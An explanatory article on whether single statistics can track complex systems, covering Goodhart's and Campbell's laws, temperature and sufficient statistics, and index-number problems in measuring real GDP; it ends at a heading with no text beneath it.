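# Can a single statistic track a complex system? GDP, Goodhart's law and proxy objectives

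## What metrics, proxies and targets are

A metric is a number calculated by a fixed rule from observations of a system. Examples include gross domestic product (GDP), which is roughly the value of what an economy produces in a year or a quarter, a school's average test score, and the score that software assigns to a chatbot's answers during training. People use metrics to follow systems too large or intricate to watch directly, and very often to steer them. Finance ministries pursue growth in GDP, education authorities reward schools for results, and AI developers adjust their models to score higher. Economists, education researchers and computer scientists have all asked whether one number can track a complex system without misleading the people who rely on it, and what happens to the number when someone tries to maximise it.

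### The vocabulary

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists some familiar stand-ins: test scores for education, GDP for welfare, citation counts for good research, and step counts for health. Suppose a woman wants to be healthier and buys a wristband that counts her steps. Her health is the true objective, the thing she cares about whether or not anyone can measure it. The step count is a proxy, a metric she uses in place of the true objective because it is easier to observe. If the wristband also recorded her sleep and pulse and combined them with her steps into one "fitness score", that score would be an aggregate, a single metric made from many different quantities.

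So far she only looks at the number. It tracks her health if the two move together closely enough for her to answer a stated question correctly from the count, such as whether she has become fitter since the spring. Then her insurer offers a discount for 10,000 steps a day. The count is now a target, because someone has attached a reward, penalty or decision to it, in this case a reward. If she tries to get the count as high as she can, it is also her proxy objective, which is what she is actually maximising. Optimisation pressure is how hard she tries to raise the count and how many ways of raising it she will consider. The pressure is low if she only takes the stairs more often, and high if she will do anything that raises the count, including putting the wristband on her dog. If she walks on an injured foot to keep the discount, the count goes up while her health gets worse. This is proxy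 failure, in which the true objective gets worse as she pushes the proxy up.

Writers define some of these terms differently. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls any number that depends on a system's state a "measure" and reserves "metric" for measures used to make decisions. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) applies "proxy failure" to any divergence between proxy and goal, even a partial one, whereas Neth uses it in the narrower sense of the injured foot example.

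### What a summary discards

If ten people each earn £20,000 a year, their mean income is £20,000, and so is their median, the income in the middle when they line up from poorest to richest. If one of them gets a rise to £220,000, the group's total income goes from £200,000 to £400,000, so the mean doubles to £40,000. The median stays at £20,000 because the other nine people still earn what they did before.

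Both figures are correct. A tax office that wants the group's total taxable income can multiply the mean by ten, whereas multiplying the median by ten would give half the true total. A shopkeeper wondering what a typical customer can afford should look at the median, because nobody in the group earns close to 40. Anyone asking how unequal the group has become needs more than the mean, which would also be 40 if all ten people earned 40 each. A summary discards information in the sense that many different states of the system produce the same number, so nobody can work back from the number to the state.

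The loss is usually much larger than in a list of ten incomes. Ribbonfarm's blog essay *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* gives the example of an economy dividing up its goods. With *n* people and *g* kinds of good, fully describing who gets what takes (*n* − 1) × *g* numbers, since the last person receives whatever the others leave. For a village of 100 people and ten goods, that is 990 numbers, and an economist who wants a single figure for social welfare has to reduce all 990 to one.

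So whether a number is misleading depends on the question it is used to answer. In the philosophy of science, *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) makes a similar point about data in general, arguing that people should judge data by their fitness for particular purposes. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) replies that the people who generate data are often not the people who use them, and that this separation can make fitness for purpose a poor tool of evaluation. Wallis's example is software for studying communities of microbes, but the same separation occurs in official statistics, where a statistical office compiles a figure to answer one question and a minister quotes it to answer another. The objection shows how easily someone can act on a number without knowing what question it was computed to answer,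 but it does not show that a number can be misleading apart from any question.

### Where the divergence comes from

A metric and a true objective can come apart for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The most obvious gap between a summary and its target is that the summary leaves out something that matters. A step count, for example, omits swimming, diet and sleep. Neth distinguishes several forms of this gap. A proxy may cover only some of the features that make up the true objective. It may cover all of them but weight them wrongly, as when someone doesn't know how much each feature matters and simply adds them up. Or it may measure something else that people believe is correlated with what they care about. These gaps exist before anyone responds to the number, and better measurement can narrow them.

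Other gaps appear later, when the system changes and an old relation no longer holds. If the woman with the wristband starts cycling to work, her steps may fall while her fitness rises, and last year's rule of thumb (more steps, better health) becomes wrong even though she has not tried to influence the count. The rule depended on her old routine, so somebody has to work out a new one.

In other cases, someone acts on the number. John and colleagues describe how French colonial officials in Hanoi in 1902, afraid of bubonic plague, paid rat catchers for every corpse they delivered. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead and opened the scheme to the general population. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Soon people noticed rats without tails running through the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents began to farm rats.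 A severed tail was decent evidence of a dead rat only while nobody was paying for tails. Changing the metric is a weaker remedy here than in the other cases, because whoever responded to the old number will respond to the new one.

Such behaviour is usually called gaming when it stays more or less within the rules. Hood and Piotrowska liken it to tax avoidance rather than tax evasion in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*. Their classic example is a Soviet cartoon, possibly apocryphal, of a factory that met its annual target for nails, which the planners had set in tons, by making one enormous nail. This broke no rule, but it was plainly not what the planners wanted.

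A proxy can diverge from its target without anyone intending to game it. John and colleagues count as an "agent" anything that a system of rewards or selection acts upon, conscious or not, including peacocks, whose tails serve peahens as a proxy for the quality of a mate. AI researchers have come to a similar view, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises as a shared finding that the gap between proxy and target widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends.

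All of this assumes that there is a definite true objective for a metric to diverge from. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) classifies metric failures in much the same way but adds the case in which the goal itself is muddled. For example, people want education to produce satisfied adults, employable adults, curious minds and informed citizens. When these aims conflict, there may be no metric that tracks them all, and the problem lies at least partly in the goals rather than the measurement.

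### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement about acting on numbers comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was thinking of money-supply targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". A regularity here is a relation that statisticians have observed between quantities, such as the amount of money in an economy and the level of incomes. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and says he had not expected anyone to use it seriously. He also points out that authorities, like the people they regulate, respond to the targets they set. They want to show that they have met a target, so they may look away when they see people manipulating the result.

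Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote this in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Hood and Piotrowska note that she was following Keith Hoskin. Her sentence now often appears under Goodhart's name, as in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimisation in AI.

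Strathern's version is broader and stronger than Goodhart's, which describes a tendency in a relation between observed quantities. Hers requires only a number and a use for it, so it also applies where nobody has estimated a statistical relation. It also drops the "tend to", which makes it too strong if taken literally. John and colleagues open their paper with Strathern's sentence but argue that the failure is often only partial. On their account, a target creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal, and it does so only where nothing in the system keeps that pressure in check.

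Campbell's law comes from Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes. As Manheim and Garrabrant quote it, the law says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

Goodhart's wording has no equivalent of that last clause. He describes a relation that collapses, so that people can no longer infer from a number what they once could. Campbell adds that the process behind the number gets worse. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police force solves. Under pressure to raise it, some American forces failed to record complaints, or delayed recording them until they had solved the crime. These evasions made the statistic less reliable. Plea bargaining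 had a worse effect, because it raised the clearance rate while making the courts do their job less well. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other, unsolved burglaries, and the more he confessed to, the lighter the sentence. Campbell's source believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

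The distinction matters in practice when someone abandons a target. If only a statistical relation has collapsed, the loss is a useful number. Damage to the process, however, can outlast the target. In Hanoi, people released their now worthless rats when the bounty ended, and the rat population surged.

### Four variants

Both laws describe an outcome without specifying the mechanism that produces it. Manheim and Garrabrant, writing with public policy and AI in mind, distinguish four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who cannot act on the goal directly and so acts through a proxy.

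- In regressional Goodhart, selecting the cases with the highest proxy values also selects the cases in which the proxy most overstates the goal.
- In extremal Goodhart, pushing the proxy to extreme values takes the system into conditions where the relation that people observed in ordinary conditions no longer holds.
- In causal Goodhart, the regulator intervenes in a way that changes or bypasses the causal link between proxy and goal, so that moving the proxy no longer moves the goal.
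- In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with goals of their own respond to the regulator's choice of proxy and so destroy its connection with the regulator's goal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, announced the classification in *New paper* (2018), which illustrates all four categories with height and skill at basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-footer in his twenties is probably not as good as the best player, who is only 6 ft 3 in (regressional). Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Somebody who takes up basketball in the hope of growing taller has the causation wrong (causal). Aspiring professionals might lie about their height (adversarial).

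The causal variant can occur without a mistake like the would-be tall person's. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building enough of them in one place changes the wind there, so the model no longer applies.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's first version of the list, denies that the regressional variant is Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, because the error was in the proxy from the start and hard selection only reveals it, without any change in the world or in any agent's behavior. But the correlation does weaken among the cases that survive selection. Manheim observes that among the very tallest people, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. He and Garrabrant call this variant the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact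 metric.

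## Temperature, a single number that works

Despite these failures, a simple statistic can sometimes track a complicated system, and temperature is the strongest example. Less than half a litre of ordinary air contains 10²² molecules, and a full description would take at least six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. That makes at least 6 × 10²² numbers, compared with 990 for the village and its goods. Yet someone who knows the air's temperature, pressure and volume can predict very accurately what it will do when heated or squeezed.

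### What temperature summarises

In an ordinary gas, temperature is proportional to the average energy with which the molecules move about. It resembles mean income in this respect, but it can be used to answer many more questions.

A more general definition helps to explain why. Tong, in *Statistical Physics*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, starts from microstates, which are complete descriptions of what every particle is doing. The entropy *S* of a body is proportional to the logarithm of the number of microstates it could be in, given its energy *E*. Its temperature *T* is then defined by

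1/*T* = ∂*S*/∂*E*

which is the rate at which entropy rises as the body gains energy. A joule of energy adds more entropy to a cold body than to a hot one. If the two touch and a joule passes from hot to cold, the cold body gains more entropy than the hot one loses, so the pair has more microstates available than before. With so many particles, the energy is overwhelmingly likely to move that way, and the flow stops when the temperatures are equal. Temperature therefore answers the question of which way heat will flow between any two bodies, whatever they are made of.

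In *Inferential Scattering* (1993), the American physicist E. T. Jaynes uses the water for his morning coffee to show how much temperature leaves out. Heating about a quart of water from 20°C to boiling takes some 72 kilocalories. To predict the rise in temperature, he needs only the energy supplied and the water's heat capacity, the energy it absorbs per degree. But the final temperature is compatible with more microstates than the water could have reached through its exact history of heating, by a factor of about *e* to the power 6.5 × 10²⁵. For comparison, the age of the universe in microseconds is about *e* to the power 55.

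Jaynes explains that the loss is harmless because the water heats up by the same amount each time, even though nobody ever repeats the experiment exactly. The pot never sits in the same place to atomic accuracy, it never holds quite the same number of molecules, and the electricity supply varies. Details that differ from one morning to the next cannot be needed to predict a result that stays the same. The argument assumes that the result is reproducible. A cook can check this every morning, but an economist has no way to check it for a financial crisis.

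Temperature does need to be combined with other variables. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore propose that an observer has chosen enough variables if their present values predict their own future as well as any longer record of the past could. The pressure, volume and temperature of a simple gas near equilibrium together pass this test. When a set of variables fails it, Shalizi and Moore expect observers to look for more.

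### Why the fluctuations are so small

Each molecule's energy changes constantly as it collides with others, but the total hardly changes. *Solutions Problem Set 0*, a handout for a University of Rochester physics course, derives the reason in a few lines.

Suppose there are *N* molecules, and that the energy of each has average *m* and standard deviation *s*. The total energy then averages *Nm*. Its variance is the average of the squared sum of all the molecules' deviations from *m*. Multiplying out that square gives *N* terms in which a deviation multiplies itself, each averaging *s*², and *N*(*N* − 1) terms in which one molecule's deviation multiplies another's. If the energies are uncorrelated, the terms that mix two molecules average zero. The variance is therefore *Ns*², the standard deviation is √*N* × *s*, and the size of the fluctuations relative to the total is

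(√*N* × *s*) / (*N* × *m*) = (1/√*N*) × (*s*/*m*)

For a gas of single atoms, *s*/*m* is about 0.8, so any one atom's energy is hard to guess. But when *N* is 10²², 1/√*N* is 10⁻¹¹, and the total energy fluctuates by only about eight parts in a trillion. At room temperature, that corresponds to about two billionths of a degree.

Averaging smooths out fluctuations much less when there are few particles. The Rochester students watched simulated gases of 8 and 1,024 particles in a box divided into three equal parts. By the same reasoning, the number of particles in one part typically varies by 50% of its average in the smaller gas and by about 4% in the larger.

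Having many molecules keeps the relative fluctuation small only if their energies depend weakly on one another. If the energies of every pair had a correlation of just 0.01, the mixed terms would no longer cancel, and because there are nearly *N*² of them, they would far outweigh the rest. The relative fluctuation would never fall below a tenth of *s*/*m*, whether the gas had a million molecules or 10²². Real molecules do affect each other, but mostly at short range, so distant parts of a gas are nearly independent. According to the Rochester handout, this can fail at phase transitions, where a substance changes from one form to another. The calculation also assumes that every molecule has the same share of the total on average, so it gives little reason to expect small fluctuations in an economy dominated by a few firms.

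Finally, gas molecules do not respond to the thermometer's reading. The instrument may absorb a little heat, but the gas follows the same physical laws however people use the number. This holds even when temperature is a target, as it is with a thermostat, which switches the heating on and off according to the reading. People can still game the reading, though, as when an office worker who wants more heat cools the sensor with a damp cloth.

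### Sufficient statistics

Averaging explains why the total energy is steady, but not why the total is the right quantity to record. Statisticians justify such a choice with the idea of a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about a given question.

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability *p*, and ten independent flips produce seven heads. Each particular sequence with seven heads has probability *p*⁷(1 − *p*)³. There are 120 such sequences, so given seven heads, each has a 1 in 120 chance, whatever the value of *p*. The order of the flips therefore adds no information about *p*, and the number of heads is enough to estimate it.

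Energy plays the same role in physics. Tong's fundamental assumption is that an isolated system in equilibrium is equally likely to be in any of the microstates available to it. Once its energy is known, the finer details add no information about its temperature, just as the order of the flips adds none about the coin. Mandelbrot (1962) drew this connection explicitly in *The Role of Sufficiency and of Estimation in Thermodynamics* and credited the physicist Leo Szilard with half-inventing sufficiency in a neglected paper on thermodynamics.

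However, a statistic is sufficient only under a particular model. Five heads followed by five tails gives the same count of heads as ten flips that alternate between heads and tails. Anyone who suspects that each flip influences the next needs the order to check, and can't recover it from the count.

### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

The coin's summary stays the same size however long the flipping goes on: a million flips still reduce to one count. In the mid-1930s Darmois, Pitman and Koopman each worked out when this is possible. Their theorem applies to data that are independent draws from a single distribution with an unknown parameter θ. It also requires that the range of possible values does not depend on θ and that the distribution is suitably smooth. Under these conditions, a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists for ever more data only if the distribution has the form

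*p*(*x* | θ) = *h*(*x*) × exp[η(θ) · *t*(*x*)] / *z*(θ)

Here *t*(*x*) is a short list of quantities calculated from one observation, and η(θ) is a list of the same length that depends only on the parameter. The factor *h*(*x*) does not involve θ, and *z*(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. A family of distributions with this form is called an exponential family, and its sufficient statistic is the sum of *t*(*x*) over all observations. For the coin, *t*(*x*) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the sum is the number of heads. For the normal distribution, or bell curve, *t*(*x*) consists of *x* and *x*², and the two sums give the mean and the variance.

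Many common distributions qualify, but the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal distribution, does not. As a Cauchy sample grows, no summary of fixed size can keep all its information about the distribution's centre.

The theorem applies only if the range of possible values doesn't depend on the unknown parameter. If values are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum, for example, the largest observation is a sufficient statistic, although the distribution belongs to no exponential family. Harold Jeffreys left this condition out of his *Theory of Probability*, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out. The theorem also requires smoothness. Otherwise, someone could interleave the digits of a thousand measurements into one very long number and call it a one-number summary.

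The theorem concerns only summaries that lose nothing relevant to θ, so it does not prove that complex systems have no adequate summary. A summary that loses something may still be good enough. The median of a large Cauchy sample, for instance, estimates the centre well. The theorem also assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is a poor description of firms that trade with each other or pupils who share a classroom. Membership of an exponential family does not guarantee a useful number either, since the fixed-size summary may contain many quantities and θ may not be what anyone cares about.

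Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* relaxes the assumption of independence. It considers systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others, though it may affect the rest indirectly. If such a system has a summary much shorter than the list of its variables, nearly all of those variables must follow the exponential form. Wentworth also expects an approximate version to hold, because small violations of the assumptions should change the conclusion only slightly. That version would cover far more real systems. Both versions assume that a short summary exists, so neither shows whether an economy has one.

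### Jaynes's account

Jaynes had reached the exponential families decades before his essay on the coffee water, by treating physics as a problem of inference. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), he proposed that someone with limited information should choose the probability distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit it. Entropy here measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, so the choice is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". For someone who knows only a system's average energy, the rule gives each microstate a probability proportional to exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the microstate's energy, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This is the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists already used for a small system in contact with large surroundings. It is an exponential family in which energy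 is the sufficient statistic and temperature sets the parameter. Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, explains that sufficiency and maximum entropy are two separate foundations for the same families.

Shalizi accepts the mathematics of maximum entropy but rejects it as a general rule. In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), he argues that it works in physics because, among very many particles, almost all the arrangements that fit the known averages look like the maximum-entropy one. It is a shortcut for counting arrangements, and it can go badly wrong elsewhere. For example, some models of random networks have two likely states with the average in between, so a model fitted to the observed average almost never produces a network like the one observed. Uffink (1996) objects to an earlier step. He finds Jaynes's case for equating expected values with observed averages unsatisfactory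 and notes that other rules lead to very different distributions.

Shalizi seems right that temperature works because of how large collections of particles behave, and that its success doesn't show that maximum entropy works in general. Jaynes himself claimed only that his method gave the best estimates possible from the available information, whether or not experiments confirmed them. Anyone who looks for the "temperature" of an economy by maximizing entropy will always get a tidy distribution for whichever average they choose, but will still have to test whether it predicts anything.

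### Where temperature fails

The temperature of a gas determines how energy is distributed among its molecules, so it gives the probability that a molecule is moving fast, but not the speed of any particular molecule. Tong remarks that it makes no sense to speak of the temperature of a single electron. Mandelbrot treats the temperature of an isolated system as an estimate of the temperature of the surroundings it might have come from. Competing definitions of an isolated system's temperature agree for large systems but give different answers for small ones.

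Temperature alone also can't answer some questions about a system's bulk properties. A kilogram of ice at 0°C absorbs about 334 kilojoules as it melts, enough to heat the resulting water to about 80°C, but its temperature stays at zero until all the ice is gone. Someone tracking its energy by temperature would miss all of this heat unless they also recorded how much ice was left. Temperature can even fall as energy rises, as it does in a black hole.

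The definition of temperature also assumes equilibrium. In Tong's account, this means that the system has been left alone long enough for its energy to spread among the particles and for every trace of its starting conditions to disappear. A steel rod with one end in boiling water and the other in ice never reaches equilibrium. Its average temperature is about 50°C, the same as a rod heated evenly to 50°C, but only the first rod will burn someone who picks it up by the hot end. In a lit fluorescent tube, the electrons have a temperature of around 10,000 kelvins while the gas around them is only warm, so there is no single temperature even at one point in the tube.

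Physicists usually give each small piece of the rod its own temperature, assuming that each piece is close to equilibrium even though the whole rod is not. Weather forecasters do the same with the atmosphere. The method works well, but it replaces the single number with thousands or millions of them.

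## Real GDP as a measure of production

An economy produces computers, haircuts and court hearings. Unlike the energies of molecules, these have no common unit, so statisticians add them up using their prices. When relative prices change, the growth of the total depends on which year's prices they use. Even in an economy with only two goods, this choice can change measured growth by a factor of 24 when everyone reports honestly and nobody tries to influence the figure.

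### How statisticians build GDP

GDP is the market value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. A final good is one that its buyer consumes, invests or exports rather than uses up in making something else. Suppose a chipmaker sells a chip for 300 to a computer maker, which sells the computer to a household for 1,000. GDP goes up by 1,000 rather than 1,300, because the price of the computer already includes the cost of the chip.

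Adding up each firm's value added gives the same total. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for inputs. If the chipmaker buys no inputs, it adds 300 and the computer maker adds 700. The total therefore depends on where firms book their value added, which is how multinationals came to distort Ireland's figures.

Because GDP values goods and services at market prices, it leaves out most things that nobody sells. A restaurant meal counts in full, but a meal cooked at home adds only the groceries. Courts and other public services have no market price, so statisticians usually value them at cost. These conventions matter to anyone who uses GDP as a stand-in for well-being, but the trouble with real GDP arises even for ordinary goods that people buy and sell.

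### Growth in a two-good economy

Suppose an economy makes only computers and haircuts.

| | Computers | Price of a computer | Haircuts | Price of a haircut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Year 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 10 |

Total spending rises from 2,000 to 2,100, so nominal GDP, which values each year's output at that year's prices, grows by 5%. That figure combines a huge rise in the number of computers with a huge fall in their price. Real GDP should isolate the change in quantities, and the obvious method is to value both years' output at the same prices.

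At year-0 prices, the output of year 1 is worth 100 × 1,000 + 110 × 10 = 101,100, compared with 2,000 for year 0, so production has grown about 51-fold. At year-1 prices, the output of year 0 is worth 1 × 10 + 100 × 10 = 1,010, compared with 2,100 for year 1, so production has grown 2.1-fold.

The first calculation is a Laspeyres index, which uses the earlier year's prices. The second is a Paasche index, which uses the later year's. If *p* stands for prices, *q* for quantities and Σ for a sum over all goods, the formulas are:

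Laspeyres = Σ*p*₀*q*₁ / Σ*p*₀*q*₀

Paasche = Σ*p*₁*q*₁ / Σ*p*₁*q*₀

Both calculations are correct. Each index averages the 100-fold rise in computers with the 1.1-fold rise in haircuts, but the weights differ. The weight on the rise in computers is the single computer's share of the value of year 0's output, which is 50% at year-0 prices and 1% at year-1 prices.

Fisher's index, which takes its name from the American economist Irving Fisher, is the geometric mean of the two:

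√(50.55 × 2.08) ≈ 10.25

By this measure, production has grown about tenfold. Dividing the growth in nominal GDP by Fisher's price index gives the same answer. The index is about 0.1024 here, because prices have fallen by about 90% on average, and 1.05 / 0.1024 is about 10.25.

A chained index compares each year only with the next and multiplies the results. Suppose there was a year in between, with 10 computers at 100 each and 105 haircuts at 10. Fisher's index then grows 3.21-fold in the first step and 3.14-fold in the second, or 10.09-fold overall. Chaining also brings the other two formulas closer together, lowering the Laspeyres figure from 51 to 30 and raising the Paasche figure from 2.1 to 3.4. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, switched to chaining in 1996 because the collapse in computer prices had made its growth estimates very sensitive to the choice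 of base year.

All this assumes that a computer in year 1 is the same product as a computer in year 0, which it rarely is. Statisticians account for better models by "hedonic" adjustment, as Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains. They treat a computer as a bundle of characteristics and measure how the price of the same characteristics has changed. The US consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, mostly because computers improved rather than because shoppers paid less for each one.

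### Does real GDP track the least revolutionised goods?

US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), John Wentworth says he thinks this looks far too low. He lists things on his desk, including a laptop and a smartphone with maps of most of the world, and reckons that the equivalent of any one of them would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all.

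His explanation is that statisticians use recent prices. He imagines an economy that produces three units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and output of brass rises to 15 units. Total output triples at the old prices but rises only 36% at the new ones. Statistical offices also move the base year forward periodically, so goods that have become cheap retroactively lose nearly all their weight. At 1960 prices, the transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars, but at today's prices they are worth what the chip costs.

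Wentworth concludes that "real GDP growth mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized". He argues that a smooth GDP curve is therefore no evidence of smooth technological progress. Real GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because the goods AI had not made cheap would dominate the total.

One of the two main objections from readers of the post was that the United States and nearly all other OECD countries now chain their figures, so they have no fixed base year. The sixfold figure that puzzled Wentworth is itself chained. He had mentioned the American switch to chaining in a disclaimer, but he thought the long-run lesson was much the same.

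The two-good economy suggests otherwise. In a chained index, the growth of each good counts roughly in proportion to its share of spending at the time. People spend 1,000 on computers every year, about half of all their spending, and computers account for nearly all of the tenfold growth. Had the output and price of computers stayed the same, real GDP would have grown by only 5%. Brass counts for less because its price falls tenfold while its output rises only fivefold, which cuts its share of spending from a half to a third. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth limited his claim to revolutions of this kind, in which the price falls by a larger factor than consumption rises. Even then, one such change does little harm to the measure. Fisher's index gives twofold growth for apples and brass, and the revolutionised good loses most of its weight in the total only if its share of spending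 keeps shrinking for years.

The second objection was that a good should get less weight in real GDP once its price has collapsed. In a competitive market, the price reflects what one more unit is worth to buyers. In year 0, 100 computers at 1,000 each would have cost fifty times everyone's total spending, so nobody would have bought that many. The 51-fold figure comes from valuing the hundredth computer at the price of the first. One commenter gave the example of wine made in 2058. No amount of money can produce it today, so its cost will fall from infinity to a few dollars, but nobody would call that a revolution.

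The same commenter set out the argument formally. Suppose people's satisfaction *u* depends on the quantities *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on that they consume. Then at any moment

(d*u*/d*t*) / (∂*u*/∂*c*₁) = Σ *p*ₖ × (d*c*ₖ/d*t*)

where *p*ₖ is the price of good *k* measured in units of good 1. The right-hand side is the growth in output at current prices. The left-hand side is the gain in satisfaction, expressed as the extra amount of good 1 that would have pleased people equally. Prices are therefore the right weights for small changes. But they carry no information about how much the first computer was worth to someone who now owns several, so nobody can stretch the formula across sixty years without further assumptions about tastes.

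Wentworth replied that current prices still undervalue a good whose early units had much more important uses than the latest ones. He also conceded, in a note added to the post, that 1960 prices would be no better as a measure of value.

His claim holds for figures at fixed recent prices but is too strong for chained figures, in which a revolutionised good keeps its weight as long as people spend heavily on it. He is still right on the point that matters most for forecasting, which is that a technology can improve enormously and leave little trace in chained GDP if spending on it shrinks. A smooth GDP curve therefore does not show that the technologies behind it advanced smoothly.

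Valuing output at old prices would not help. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. Output at old prices would rise enormously, but the world would be much as before, except that people on the beach could drink juice for free.

### Requirements that no index can meet

Irving Fisher hoped the right formula would settle such disputes. In the early 1920s, he set out to select a universally valid index by subjecting candidate formulas to a series of tests (Cruz e Silva and Almeida, 2020, *The Making of Index Numbers in the Early 1920s*).

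The time reversal test requires an index to return to 1 when the economy goes from one year to another and back again. The Laspeyres index fails this test. In the two-good economy, it first rises 50.55-fold. If the economy then returned to its year-0 state, the index would fall to 0.48 of its new level, showing 24-fold growth over the round trip even though production was back where it began. According to Diewert (2021), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, failures of this sort so upset the Dutch economist Pierson that in 1896 he proposed abandoning index numbers altogether. Diewert lists 20 tests and shows that only Fisher's formula passes them all, but he adds that some of the tests are controversial and that a different list favours a different formula.

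Even Fisher's index fails the circular test, which requires a direct comparison between two years to match the comparison through any year in between. The two-good economy grew 10.25-fold in the direct comparison but 10.09-fold through the intermediate year. Diewert shows that, given a few mild conditions, the only price indexes that pass are weighted geometric averages of the individual price changes, with weights that never change. Constant weights are a poor fit for an economy in which spending shifts between goods, as it does when computers go from almost nothing to a large share of the total.

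The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch found a sharper conflict. Frisch (1930), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Regarding the Form of an Index Number*, considered three requirements among others:

- The comparison between two years must not depend on which third year serves as the base.
- A change of units, such as from pounds to kilograms, must not affect the index.
- The index must not become zero, infinite or undefined because a single price or quantity falls to zero.

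He proved that no smooth index calculated only from the two years' data can meet all three. An index that meets the first two must be the product of the individual price changes, each raised to a fixed power, and a factor that depends only on how much people spend on each good. Such an index falls to zero when one price does, unless the spending factor offsets the fall. If it does, the index becomes infinite when a quantity falls to zero. Frisch said he would rather give up the second requirement than the third, because goods often enter or leave the market.

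Later work confirmed the conflict among Fisher's tests. Swamy (1965), in *Consistency of Fisher's Tests*, concluded that the theory has no consistent set of rules for choosing a formula. Eichhorn (1976), in *Fisher's Tests Revisited*, found that even much weaker versions of the tests could not all hold together, although dropping any one of them removed the contradiction. Eichhorn and Voeller wrote a book on the problem, *Theory of the Price Index*.

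Eichhorn showed that it is also impossible to give each year its own price level and quantity level that multiply to give nominal GDP, if prices and quantities can vary independently. Diewert gives a short proof. If every price is 1, nominal GDP equals the number of items, so the quantity level must be proportional to the number of items, whatever they are. But then 1 computer and 100 haircuts would always count as the same quantity as 100 computers and 1 haircut, even though at year-0 prices the first bundle is worth 2,000 and the second 100,010. Such levels can exist if buyers choose quantities in response to prices.

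Statistical offices chain real GDP even though chained indexes fail the circular test. *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (johnswentworth, 2024) shows how large the resulting error could be. In year 1, good A costs $1 and good B costs $10, and people buy ten of A and one of B. In year 2, at the same prices, they buy one of A and ten of B. The prices swap in year 3, people return to ten of A and one of B in year 4, and the prices swap back in year 5. Prices and quantities are now the same as in year 1, but chained real GDP has risen 25-fold.

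No group of buyers with fixed tastes would choose one of A and ten of B in year 2, when they could easily have afforded the opposite bundle, and then do the reverse in year 4. Trammell has a more troubling example, because it needs no change in tastes. An economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances eventually grows by 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their income on music, so growth in real GDP falls from 5% towards 1%, although food output still grows by 5%. If the music later disappears, real GDP itself falls. The economy ends up with as much food as it would have had without the quartets, but a lower real GDP.

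Real GDP is guaranteed to avoid this path dependence only if everyone has the same tastes and rich and poor divide their budgets in the same proportions. The second condition fails, because a starving person spends a far larger share on food than a billionaire does.

The problem is usually small when prices and quantities change by a few per cent a year, because the main formulas then nearly agree. Comparisons between countries provide similar evidence. There, the circular test requires that comparing France with Japan directly give the same result as comparing them through Brazil. *The Empirical Welfare Content of International Price and Income Comparisons* (2025) tested the effect of adjusting Fisher's index to pass this test. The share of country pairs outside the range allowed by a model of consumers' preferences rose by only about 2 percentage points. The impossibility results therefore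 do little to undermine last quarter's growth figure, but they matter much more for claims about electronics production over sixty years or about an economy that AI has transformed.

### Free services and AI

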